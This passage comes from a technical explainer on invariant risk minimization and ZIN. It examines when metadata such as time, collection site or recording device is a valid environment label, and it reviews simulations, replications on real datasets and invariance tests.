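When severity adds 3 points at both hospitals, the bound is 1.5/1.12, or 1.34, and the actual error is 1.2. The numerator is unknown in practice, so the formula is mainly useful for calculating how large a violation would have to be to change a conclusion.

The inclusion restriction is guaranteed to hold if hidden causes do not bias the relation between X and Y in at least one environment, even if the analyst does not know which one. An example would be a hospital that assigns doses at random.

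Estimation error can also make the adjustment remove all the variation in X. This happens if the true contrast is zero but the estimated one is a tiny multiple of X. Schur and colleagues therefore add random noise to the estimated contrast, in proportion to its uncertainty. In six sets of simulations, this version had the lowest average error of the methods they compared when the sample size exceeded 2,000, including in three settings where they did not impose the inclusion restriction.

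They also tested it on data from a video platform, where one training environment contained videos chosen by a recommender system and the other contained videos chosen at random. The task was to estimate how six attributes of a video relate to viewing time. The average error was 0.019, compared with 0.095 for the next best method and 0.171 for anchor regression. The benchmark suits the method well because it has a randomized training environment, which few metadata variables have, and because the reference values came from separate data collected under the same random policy.

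## Experiments with valid and invalid variables

Researchers can test the fixed-mechanism and variation conditions directly in a simulation, because they know its causal graph. Lin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2022, along with experiments on real datasets whose causal graphs are unknown.

### One simulated map, five choices of Z

The simulated data were points on a square map. The invariant feature matched the label 80% of the time everywhere on the map. The spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, and only the second coordinate determined which half a point was in. ZIN, which learns its partition from Z, was trained with five different inputs as Z. The table shows its accuracy over four test sets in which the spurious association ranged from very strong to reversed. ERM and EIIL, which use no Z, are included for comparison.

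| Input used as Z | Condition violated | Mean accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate | none | 78.79% | 77.21% |
| Both coordinates | none | 78.80% | 77.25% |
| First coordinate | variation | 56.30% | 16.84% |
| The features | fixed mechanism | 59.85% | 25.99% |
| The features and the label | fixed mechanism | 71.09% | 58.85% |
| ERM | – | 56.23% | 16.60% |
| EIIL | – | 71.00% | 58.72% |

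The two coordinates differ only in their relation to the spurious association, so the 60-point gap between their results can be attributed to the variation condition. Splitting the map by the first coordinate puts equal parts of both regions on each side, so the spurious feature matches the label about 90% of the time on both sides. ZIN therefore has no difference to penalise and scores the same as ERM. With the second coordinate, ZIN's worst accuracy is within three points of 80%, the most that a model can reach with the invariant feature alone, and adding the first coordinate does not lower it.

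The poor result with the features as Z also fits the theory, because ZIN's objective and ERM's then favour the same model. ZIN still scored nine points higher than ERM, presumably because its two-stage training only approximates the objective.

The result is harder to explain when ZIN's input is the features and the label. This input violates the fixed-mechanism condition, yet ZIN's worst accuracy was 42 points above ERM's and almost identical to that of EIIL, which also forms its groups from features and labels. The theory shows that a harmful partition exists, but training may instead produce one close to the ideal partition, which splits the examples by whether the spurious feature matches the label.

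The experiment did not include a metadata variable that changes the label mechanism, or one that the label affects. To test the first kind, the simulation could have made the invariant feature match the label 85% of the time in one half of the map and 75% in the other. The simulation is therefore strong evidence for the variation condition, but support for the fixed-mechanism condition still comes mainly from the derivations.

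### Time as the environment variable

In a second simulation, Z was the time of each observation. The invariant feature again matched the label 80% of the time throughout. In the hardest setting, the spurious feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 90% in the second. Time meets both conditions by construction. The worst test accuracies were:

- ERM: 7.57%
- ZIN, with time as Z: 64.69%
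- IRM, with the two true periods as environments: 65.33%

ZIN therefore lost almost no accuracy by finding the periods itself. But both methods fell about 15 points short of the 80% that the invariant feature allows, even though the environment labels were perfect. When the spurious feature's agreement fell to 70% instead of 90% in the second period, both reached about 75%. Weak variation makes training harder even when Z is valid.

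*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) repeated this simulation ten times and found similar averages: 8.04% for ERM, 67.45% for ZIN and 68.72% for IRM. It gives the spurious feature's lowest rate of agreement in the test sets as 0.1%, which fits both papers' results. Lin and colleagues give this rate as 10%, but a model that followed the feature would then be right about 10% of the time, more often than ERM was.

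*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes the same setting but reports a mean accuracy of 86.70% for IRM. With the same four test sets, no model should average more than about 80%, because the spurious feature matches the label half the time across them combined and so carries no information. The figures probably come from an easier setting, so they do not count as a replication.

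### Why a good test score does not validate Z

With real data, an analyst can see the test score but not the causal graph. A variable that violates the fixed-mechanism condition can still produce a good score, because a method can perform well despite a small penalty on the invariant feature if the penalty on the spurious feature is much larger.

Suppose two equally large sites have slightly different labelling habits, so that the invariant feature matches the label 77% of the time at one and 73% at the other. The spurious feature matches it 95% of the time at the first and 70% at the second. The ZIN objective has these components, in bits:

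| Features kept | Uncertainty left | Penalty per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 |
| Invariant | 0.811 | 0.0015 |
| Spurious | 0.669 | 0.085 |
| Both | 0.563 | 0.068 |

The method selects only the invariant feature for any λ between about 4 and 120. The resulting model would do well on a test that reverses the spurious association, even though the site is not a valid environment label. A poor score is also ambiguous, because it can come from an invalid Z, too little variation, a badly chosen λ or a failure in training.

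The two papers above and *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later repeated ZIN's experiments on real data. The three papers are independent of ZIN's authors but not of one another, since Zhao-Rong Lai is an author of all three. Each also proposes a method that competes with ZIN.

### House prices and the year of construction

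Lin and colleagues trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on houses built between 1950 and 2000. They used the year of construction as Z and normalised prices within each year. IRM used five ten-year blocks as environments. ZIN's worst squared error was 0.4815, compared with 0.6703 for ERM. The table gives the worst errors by year of publication.

| Method | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
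|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.67 | 0.62 | not reported | 0.64 |
| ZIN | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| IRM | 0.68 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| EIIL | 1.39 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

ZIN clearly beat ERM in two of the three papers that report both. In the 2024 paper, the two methods tied, but ZIN's error had a standard deviation of 0.29 across ten runs, so its average is imprecise. EIIL's results vary so much that differences in implementation probably matter as much as the choice of Z.

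A house's price cannot affect when it was built, so the year built meets one of the requirements, but the others are doubtful. Even with normalised prices, an extra bathroom may add more to the price of houses built in some years than in others. Selection is another problem, because only houses still standing can be sold. If most of the badly built houses from 1910 are gone but those from 1940 remain, two houses with the same recorded features will tend to differ in build quality according to their year.

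Lin and colleagues also list the year among the 17 predictive variables for each house. If the model received it as a feature, any set of features that included the year would incur no penalty.

If the year is a valid environment label, so is the decade. Yet IRM with ten-year blocks did not beat ERM in any of the three papers that compared them. The blocks may have been too small or too similar, or the year may not be a valid label, and the test errors do not show which explanation is correct.

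Wang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by corrupting Z, the year of construction. They used a variant of IRM that penalises the absolute slope of the loss and infers its environments from Z. Its worst error was 0.57 with the real years, 0.86 after they shuffled the years among the houses, and 0.81 when they replaced every year with zero. The year therefore contained useful information. But shuffled years should at worst reduce the method to ERM, which had an error of 0.64 in the paper's main comparison, so part of the gap seems to come from the harm done by meaningless environments rather than the benefit of real ones. Shuffling also doesn't test whether the year is a valid variable, because it removes any improper link between the year and the price along with the useful variation.

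They ran the same test on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The method inferred environments from six variables, including age, education and weekly working hours. Shuffling these variables left its accuracy on the worst group at 80.92%. Supplying the true groups, defined by race and sex, did not improve it. ZIN reached 78.7% on this task and ERM 78.5%.

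The theory predicts this, because the six variables are also among the features. Education and working hours are also plausible direct causes of income, and Lin and colleagues' own rule excludes direct causes from Z. The invalid choice did no visible harm because ZIN barely changed the model.

### Location and climate in land-cover data

The land-cover task is to classify vegetation and terrain from a series of satellite measurements. The models train on places outside Africa and face their main test in Africa. Lin and colleagues compared two candidates for Z:

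| Method | Accuracy outside Africa | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.92% | 58.31% |
| ERM with climate as extra features | 76.58% | 54.78% |
| ZIN with climate as Z | 72.56% | 62.50% |
| ZIN with location as Z | 72.18% | 66.06% |

The paper attributes the lower score for climate to a violation of its conditions, because climate contains information about the label. However, climate violates the conditions only if it still adds information about the label once the invariant features are known. Adding climate to ERM's features slightly improves accuracy outside Africa, but this does not show a violation either, because a valid environment label can also improve predictions when added to all the features.

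The main problem with climate is that it affects what grows in a place. Location has the same problem, because latitude and longitude largely determine rainfall and temperature and also reflect soil and farming history. Location also distinguishes the Sahara from the Amazon, so Tan and colleagues' claim that it is irrelevant to predicting land cover is hard to believe.

The task is also anticausal, because the land cover produces the satellite signal. Forest is more common in some regions than in others, so location and climate violate the condition that ZIN relies on, even if forest looks the same from space in every region. The two variables might meet the reversed condition, which requires each type of land cover to produce the same signal everywhere, but ZIN would then need label reweighting. Even that condition is doubtful, since grassland in a wet region may look different from grassland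 in a dry one.

The ranking of the two variables is also uncertain. Location beat climate by 3.6 points, but Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three runs of ZIN with location, so the gap could be chance. None of the three later papers tested climate as Z. The advantage over ERM in Africa was 7.8 points in the original paper, 0.7 in the 2024 paper and 3.9 in the 2026 paper. The original comparison used ERM results from earlier work by other researchers, which may explain part of its larger advantage.

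### Face annotations and smiling

For the photographs of celebrities (the CelebA dataset), Lin and colleagues selected training images in which most women smile and most men do not. They then used up to seven annotations as Z: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under eyes and chubby. ZIN's worst accuracy was about 20 points higher with all seven than with one. The later papers used the same seven and report these worst accuracies:

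| Method | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6% | 62.1% | not reported | 47.1% |
| EIIL | 50.5% | 54.2% | 72.4% | 49.5% |
| ZIN with seven annotations | 67.3% | 76.2% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| IRM with gender | 75.0% | 80.8% | 74.1% | 72.2% |

ZIN beat ERM by 14 to 20 points wherever a paper reports both. But in the 2025 paper, EIIL received the same annotations as ZIN and beat it by 12 points.

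The most doubtful annotation is high cheekbones. *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018) found that it was closely related to smiling and suggested that people are more likely to be seen as having high cheekbones when they smile.

*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) measured the link in another way. It altered photographs to change the output of a smile classifier, then measured how much the outputs of classifiers for other attributes changed. The output for high cheekbones changed by 0.90 for each unit of change in the smiling output. The figures for big nose and young, two of the other annotations in Z, were 0.25 and −0.27. The cheekbone figure is what one would expect if annotators had judged cheekbones partly by the smile. However, these figures are not correlations between the annotations themselves,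 and a classifier may have learned to recognise high cheekbones by the smile.

If so, high cheekbones violates the fixed-mechanism condition in the same way as the scanner that doctors chose after a provisional diagnosis. ZIN's improvement does not rule this out. The other six annotations may have produced the improvement, or the penalty on gender may have outweighed an improper penalty on the invariant features. High cheekbones may even have helped. Most of the gain came as the number of annotations rose from one to four, and high cheekbones was the fourth if Lin and colleagues added them in the order listed. Retraining without it would show how much the result depends on it, but not whether the other six are valid.

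Lin and colleagues checked the variation condition, at least for gender, by comparing how often smiling matched gender in the two environments that ZIN inferred. The rates differed. This check was possible because they had created the spurious association themselves. They could not check the fixed-mechanism condition in the same way, because nobody has labelled the invariant features of a smiling face.

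IRM's high scores are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Lin and colleagues gave IRM the gender annotation to create an ideal partition, and the three later papers describe gender itself as the environment label. But gender is the spurious feature, so it should fail both conditions. In the pooled data from process A, using X_s as the environment label gives a penalty of 0.30 bits per unit of λ if the model uses X_v alone, and no penalty if it uses X_s, with or without X_v. The objective would keep both features at every λ, as ERM does. Yet IRM had the highest worst-case accuracy of the four methods in every column of the table. The researchers may have formed the groups by whether gender matched the label, which would expose the spurious association. If they did use gender alone, the improvement must come from some effect of training that the objective does not capture.

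## Checking time, site and device before using them

A good test score cannot validate a metadata variable Z, and an analyst cannot test the fixed-mechanism condition directly because it refers to X_v, which the analyst does not know. (Anyone who knew X_v could train on it and would not need environments.) The analyst can search the data for sets of features that make the label Y independent of Z, as in invariant causal prediction. Such a search can cast doubt on Z but cannot establish that it is valid.

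### What rejections and acceptances mean

If a reliable test rejects every set of recorded features, the fixed-mechanism condition fails for those features, because X_v must be one of the sets tested. The test result alone does not show why. Z may affect the label, or the label may affect Z. A cause missing from the data may differ between the values of Z. A hidden variable may affect both X_v and Y, which makes even a valid instrument fail the test. If the label causes the features, a difference in label frequencies between the values of Z is enough for the test to reject.

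An accepted set is weaker evidence. The follow-up clinic depended on the drug and was an effect of the label, yet the drug passed the invariance test. If Z is a coin toss, every set passes. With small samples, the test also accepts sets because it lacks the power to reject them. One simulation in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* searched 210 sets of four features, at most one of which could be the four direct causes. On average, the test accepted 25 sets with samples of 500 and four with samples of 2,000. Z was valid in that simulation, but the same lack of power would let sets pass with an invalid Z.

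### Why a test on all the features misleads

Training one model on all the features and another on the features plus Z, then rejecting Z if it improves the predictions, gives the wrong answer. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* includes this comparison among its invariance tests, but applies it to one candidate set of features at a time rather than to all the features at once.

In process A, the environment label is valid by construction. Yet when X_v = 1 and X_s = 0, Y equals 1 with probability 0.43 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The environment improves the prediction because it indicates how reliable X_s is. X_s is a collider between Y and Z, so conditioning on all the features, including X_s, makes Y and Z dependent.

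The variation condition actually requires this dependence, because the full set of features includes the spurious ones. If there are any spurious features, a Z that adds nothing to the full set cannot expose all of them. The four combinations all occur among the earlier examples:

| Variable | Is the label mechanism fixed across its values? | Does it predict Y given all the features? |
|---|---|---|
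| Hospital that changes only prescribing | yes | yes |
| Coin toss | yes | no |
| Period before or after a new disease definition | no | yes |
| Follow-up clinic that depends on the drug | no | no |

### Why invariance tests give false alarms

Testing a candidate set is the right approach but hard to do reliably. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* notes that no useful test of conditional independence keeps its nominal error rate without assumptions about the data. Every practical test assumes that the label depends on the features in some reasonably simple way.

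A wrong assumption can make a valid Z produce a false cause. In an example from that paper, Z shifts X1, and

Y = X1 + 0.5 · X1² + noise

X2 = X1² + the noise in Y + further noise

The two noise terms are Gaussian with equal variance. Given both features, the best prediction of Y is exactly X1 + 0.5 · X2, so a linear test accepts {X1, X2}. It rejects {X1}, the true cause, because a straight line can't fit the curved relationship between X1 and Y, and its errors vary with Z. The procedure then returns X2, an effect of Y, even though Z meets the fixed-mechanism condition.

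Tests can also miss violations. Suppose Y = 2X + noise in one environment and Y = −X + noise in another, with equal sample sizes and the same symmetric distributions of X and noise. A regression on the pooled data gives a slope of 0.5. The residuals are 1.5X + noise in the first environment and −1.5X + noise in the second. These have the same distribution, so a test that compares only residual distributions accepts X as an invariant predictor. Checking whether the residuals are correlated with X within each environment would reveal the problem.

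In the paper's simulations, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 made the procedure worse at finding the cause of one variable. The paper's explanation is that small biases in the fitted regressions became statistically significant, so the test rejected the true cause too often. The final output still contained false causes in about 5% of runs or fewer, partly because rejecting the true set often leaves an empty output. A low rate of false causes is therefore little help in judging whether a rejection counts against Z.

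The earlier simulations in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* measured how often tests falsely rejected the true causes. Two natural tests did so at rates of 0.493 and 1.000, against a nominal rate of 0.05.

The test with the rate of 0.493 compares residuals among examples with similar predictions. But a young smoker and an old non-smoker can have the same predicted risk. If the model overestimates one and underestimates the other, and one site has more young smokers, the residuals differ between sites even when the label mechanism is the same.

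The other test, the generalised covariance measure, checks whether errors in predicting the label are correlated with errors in predicting the environment. It is valid only if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, a condition that fails here because the features nearly determine the environment. Weakening the regularisation from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ lowered the false-rejection rate to 0.133. The paper attributes the failure to poor overlap, not regularisation, but the size of the drop suggests that regularisation caused much of the failure.

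Grouping examples by their features is a partial remedy. It also relies on a more flexible regression, which reduces the bias that differs between environments. The table shows what each step adds.

| Test | False rejections: linear mechanism | False rejections: mechanism that levels off | Detects an effect added to the true causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible regression only | 0.060 | 0.160 | 86% |
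| Also groups by features | 0.067 | 0.087 | 28% |
| Also adjusts for features within groups | 0.040 | 0.080 | 16% |

Each error rate comes from 150 runs, so a perfectly calibrated test could easily produce a rate of 0.067, while 0.087 is about two standard errors too high. Grouping also reduces the test's power. It makes a rejection more credible but an acceptance less so, and an analyst may want to run the test both with and without grouping.

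An analyst can also check the error rate on the actual features by fitting a model of Y on the candidate set, simulating new labels from the model while keeping the real features and Z, and counting how often the test rejects that set. Every rejection is false because the model does not use Z to simulate the labels. The check covers only mechanisms like the fitted one, and the analyst cannot confirm from the data that the real mechanism is among them.

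### A check based on mutual information

A paper from October 2026, *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, proposes a simpler check. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The check has two parts:

1. The environment must share at least 0.05 nats with at least one feature.
2. After training an ordinary model on the features, the analyst takes the information that the environment shares with the label and subtracts the information that it shares with the model's predictions. The paper treats a difference near or below zero as a sign that the features account for any link between environment and label.

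All four of the paper's datasets passed the check, and the strongest feature link in each was at least 0.396 nats. But the check performs poorly on examples where we know the answer. In every example in the table, the model's prediction follows the drug (X_s), as an accurate model's would.

| Variable used as the environment | Condition it violates | Strongest link to a feature | Label link minus prediction link |
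|---|---|---|---|
| The two environments of process A | none | 0 | 0 |
| Regions that differ only in exposure | variation | 0.193 | 0.024 |
| Scanner chosen after a provisional diagnosis | fixed mechanism | 0.168 | 0.200 |
| Follow-up clinic that depends on the drug | fixed mechanism | 0.368 | −0.202 |

The only valid environment label fails the first part because each feature on its own has the same distribution in both environments. The first part does exclude variables unconnected to the data, such as a coin toss. But the variation condition concerns how the features relate to the target label, so a shift in the features alone does not meet it.

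The second part is relevant to the fixed-mechanism condition. It flags the scanner but passes the follow-up clinic, which is linked to the predictions through its strong link to the drug. It also gives exactly zero when a new labelling rule weakens the effect of a cause without changing how often each label or prediction occurs. Comparing two overall associations therefore cannot replace a test that conditions on the features. Neither part tests whether Z is an effect of the label, whether Z and the label share a hidden cause, or whether selection links them.

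The check could miss a violation in one of the four datasets, which contains sensor data from heavy trucks. The paper's environments for these data were clusters of residuals from a preliminary classifier. Computing a residual requires the label, so these environments could violate the fixed-mechanism condition. Their mutual information with the label was 0.000 nats, but a variable computed from the label can be independent of it overall and still depend on it once X_v is known. Failures are also very rare in these data, which keeps the maximum possible mutual information low. If 1% of trucks failed, no variable could share more than 0.056 nats with the label.

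The paper also assumes that the relation between the label and all the features together is the same in every environment. Under that assumption, the environments cannot meet the variation condition if any feature is spurious.

### What tests for instruments add

Two tests for instruments can help when X_v and the label may share a hidden cause. Pearl's instrumental inequality, from *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (1995), applies to a treatment X with separate categories. If Z is a valid instrument, then for every value x

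Σ_y max_z P(X = x and Y = y given Z = z) ≤ 1

A variable that meets the fixed-mechanism condition with X as X_v always satisfies this, because the sum then equals the largest value of P(X = x given Z = z). So if Z violates it, Z can be neither an instrument for X nor an environment label with X as the invariant feature.

However, the inequality detects only large violations. Suppose a share p of patients is exposed at each of two sites, and the risk among exposed patients differs between the sites by d. The sum for exposed patients is then p(1 + d). If p is 0.5, the sum cannot exceed 1 even if all exposed patients fall ill at one site and none at the other. If p is 0.9, any difference above about 0.11 violates the inequality.

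The auxiliary-based independence test also covers continuous treatments. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models*. It assumes that the label Y is a function of the treatment X plus a term that includes the hidden causes. The analyst looks for a function h for which the mean of Y − h(X) is the same at every value of the candidate instrument Z, then tests whether Y − h(X) is fully independent of Z, as it should be if Z is a valid instrument.

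Some invalid variables also pass the test. In the earlier example, Z directly raised Y and X had no effect on Y, but subtracting 0.25X from Y completely hides Z's direct effect, so Z passes.

These tests are most useful after an ordinary invariance test has rejected X. If Z then passes as an instrument, a hidden common cause of X and Y becomes a more plausible explanation for the rejection, and the analyst can consider instrumental methods instead of IRM or ZIN.

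### Questions about how the data arose

The remaining evidence has to come from knowledge of how people collected and labelled the data. Five questions cover the conditions:

1. What set the value of Z? The answer may reveal a hidden common cause.
2. Could the label, or somebody's expectation of it, have influenced Z?
3. Do labelling rules or label frequencies differ between values of Z? Different rules violate the fixed-mechanism condition. Different frequencies call for reweighting if the label causes the features.
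4. Who is missing from the data, and does the answer depend on both Z and the label?
5. Which spurious associations does Z change?

### Calendar time

The label cannot influence a case's date if the date records an event that happened regardless of the label. The main risks are that the labelling rules or unrecorded causes changed over time. An analyst can check for a change in the rules by mixing, say, 200 old cases with 200 recent ones, removing the dates and having one team relabel them all. If the new labels disagree with the originals in different ways for the two periods, the rules probably changed. Relabelling cannot reveal a change in unrecorded causes.

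Label frequencies often change over time as well. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* uses ten consecutive batches of gas-sensor readings, collected over 36 months, as environments for identifying gases. The gas causes the readings, so this task is anticausal. The mutual information between batch and label is 0.132 nats, so the mix of gases changed across batches, and IRM or ZIN would need label reweighting. Ageing also changed how the sensors respond to a given gas, and only readings unaffected by this drift could serve as X_v.

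Time can serve as an environment label in the following case. A factory records the temperature and thickness of each weld, and a laboratory checks every weld for internal cracks by the same standard for two years. Factory inspectors flag welds that look cracked, and in the second year they also flag cosmetic flaws. The year changes the relation between flags and cracks but not how temperature and thickness cause cracks, provided the steel and other unrecorded causes of cracks stay the same.

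Loan date does not work as an environment label when a bank predicts default within a year, because unemployment changes the risk for borrowers with the same recorded income and recent loans have incomplete labels. Suppose 10% of loans default within a year, half of them in the first six months. Of 1,000 loans issued six months ago, the bank knows of 50 defaults and has no final outcome for the other 950. Dropping the undecided loans gives a default rate of 100%, and counting them as repaid gives 5%. Using only loans that are at least a year old fixes the labels, but unemployment still changes the risk.

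### Collection site

The site a person goes to usually depends on factors such as where they live, what they can afford or how ill a doctor thinks they are, and each of these can also affect the label. Sites may also have their own annotators, so an analyst should check whether one team or laboratory labelled all the cases.

Missing labels need extra attention because sites often test different shares of their patients. Jia and Bradic (2026), in *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data*, predict the missing labels with a separate model for each environment and use the cases with known labels to correct for prediction errors. Their guarantees depend on the share of missing labels and on the bias of those models. They also assume that labelled and unlabelled cases within an environment come from the same distribution, which is false if a site tests only patients who already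 look ill. Comparing the features of labelled and unlabelled patients at each site can reveal some of this selection, but not selection based on unrecorded signs.

Site can serve as an environment label if ambulances take emergency patients to whichever of two hospitals is on duty, both hospitals test everyone, and one central laboratory makes the diagnoses. The hospitals may differ in how readily they prescribe a drug that appears among the features. Since the rota doesn't depend on who the patients are, their ages and exposures should be similar at both hospitals. A clear imbalance would suggest that crews sometimes depart from the rota. If the patients are balanced, an analyst would need IRM or ZIN, because invariant causal prediction would select no features.

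Site fails as an environment label if the two environments are a specialist heart centre and a district hospital, and the task is to predict heart attacks from recorded risk factors. Family doctors refer patients to the specialist centre because of worrying symptoms that nobody records, so its patients are more likely to have a heart attack than district hospital patients with the same recorded risk factors. Recording the symptoms that led to each referral could fix this.

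### Recording device

A device is a good candidate for an environment label when it affects how the features look but does not help produce the label. It often has the same problems as time and site, because hospitals buy their own machines and replace them at particular dates. If a new scanner arrives in the same month as a new diagnostic guideline, comparing scanners also compares guidelines. Comparing two devices used at the same site and time is cleaner.

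Suppose a department sends each patient to whichever of two scanners is free. Every patient has a biopsy, and the pathologists do not see the scan. One scanner prints a mark on the images of urgent patients, who more often have the disease, and the other prints none. The scanner is a valid environment label for predicting the biopsy result if the visible signs of disease look the same on both scanners, which the department can check by scanning a few patients twice. The task is anticausal, but the queue should keep the disease equally common on both scanners, so no reweighting is necessary. If doctors ordered biopsies only after seeing a suspicious image, the scanner could affect who receives a label, and comparing the two scanners would no longer be safe.

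The device fails as an environment label when it measures the label being predicted. Suppose a clinic diagnoses high blood pressure from a single reading above 140, and replaces its monitor with one that reads 5 points higher. Each patient's readings have a standard deviation of 8 on either monitor. A patient whose true pressure is 138 then receives the diagnosis with probability 0.40 on the old monitor and 0.65 on the new one. Measuring the same patients with both monitors would reveal the offset, and subtracting 5 points from the new readings before applying the threshold would restore a common labelling rule.
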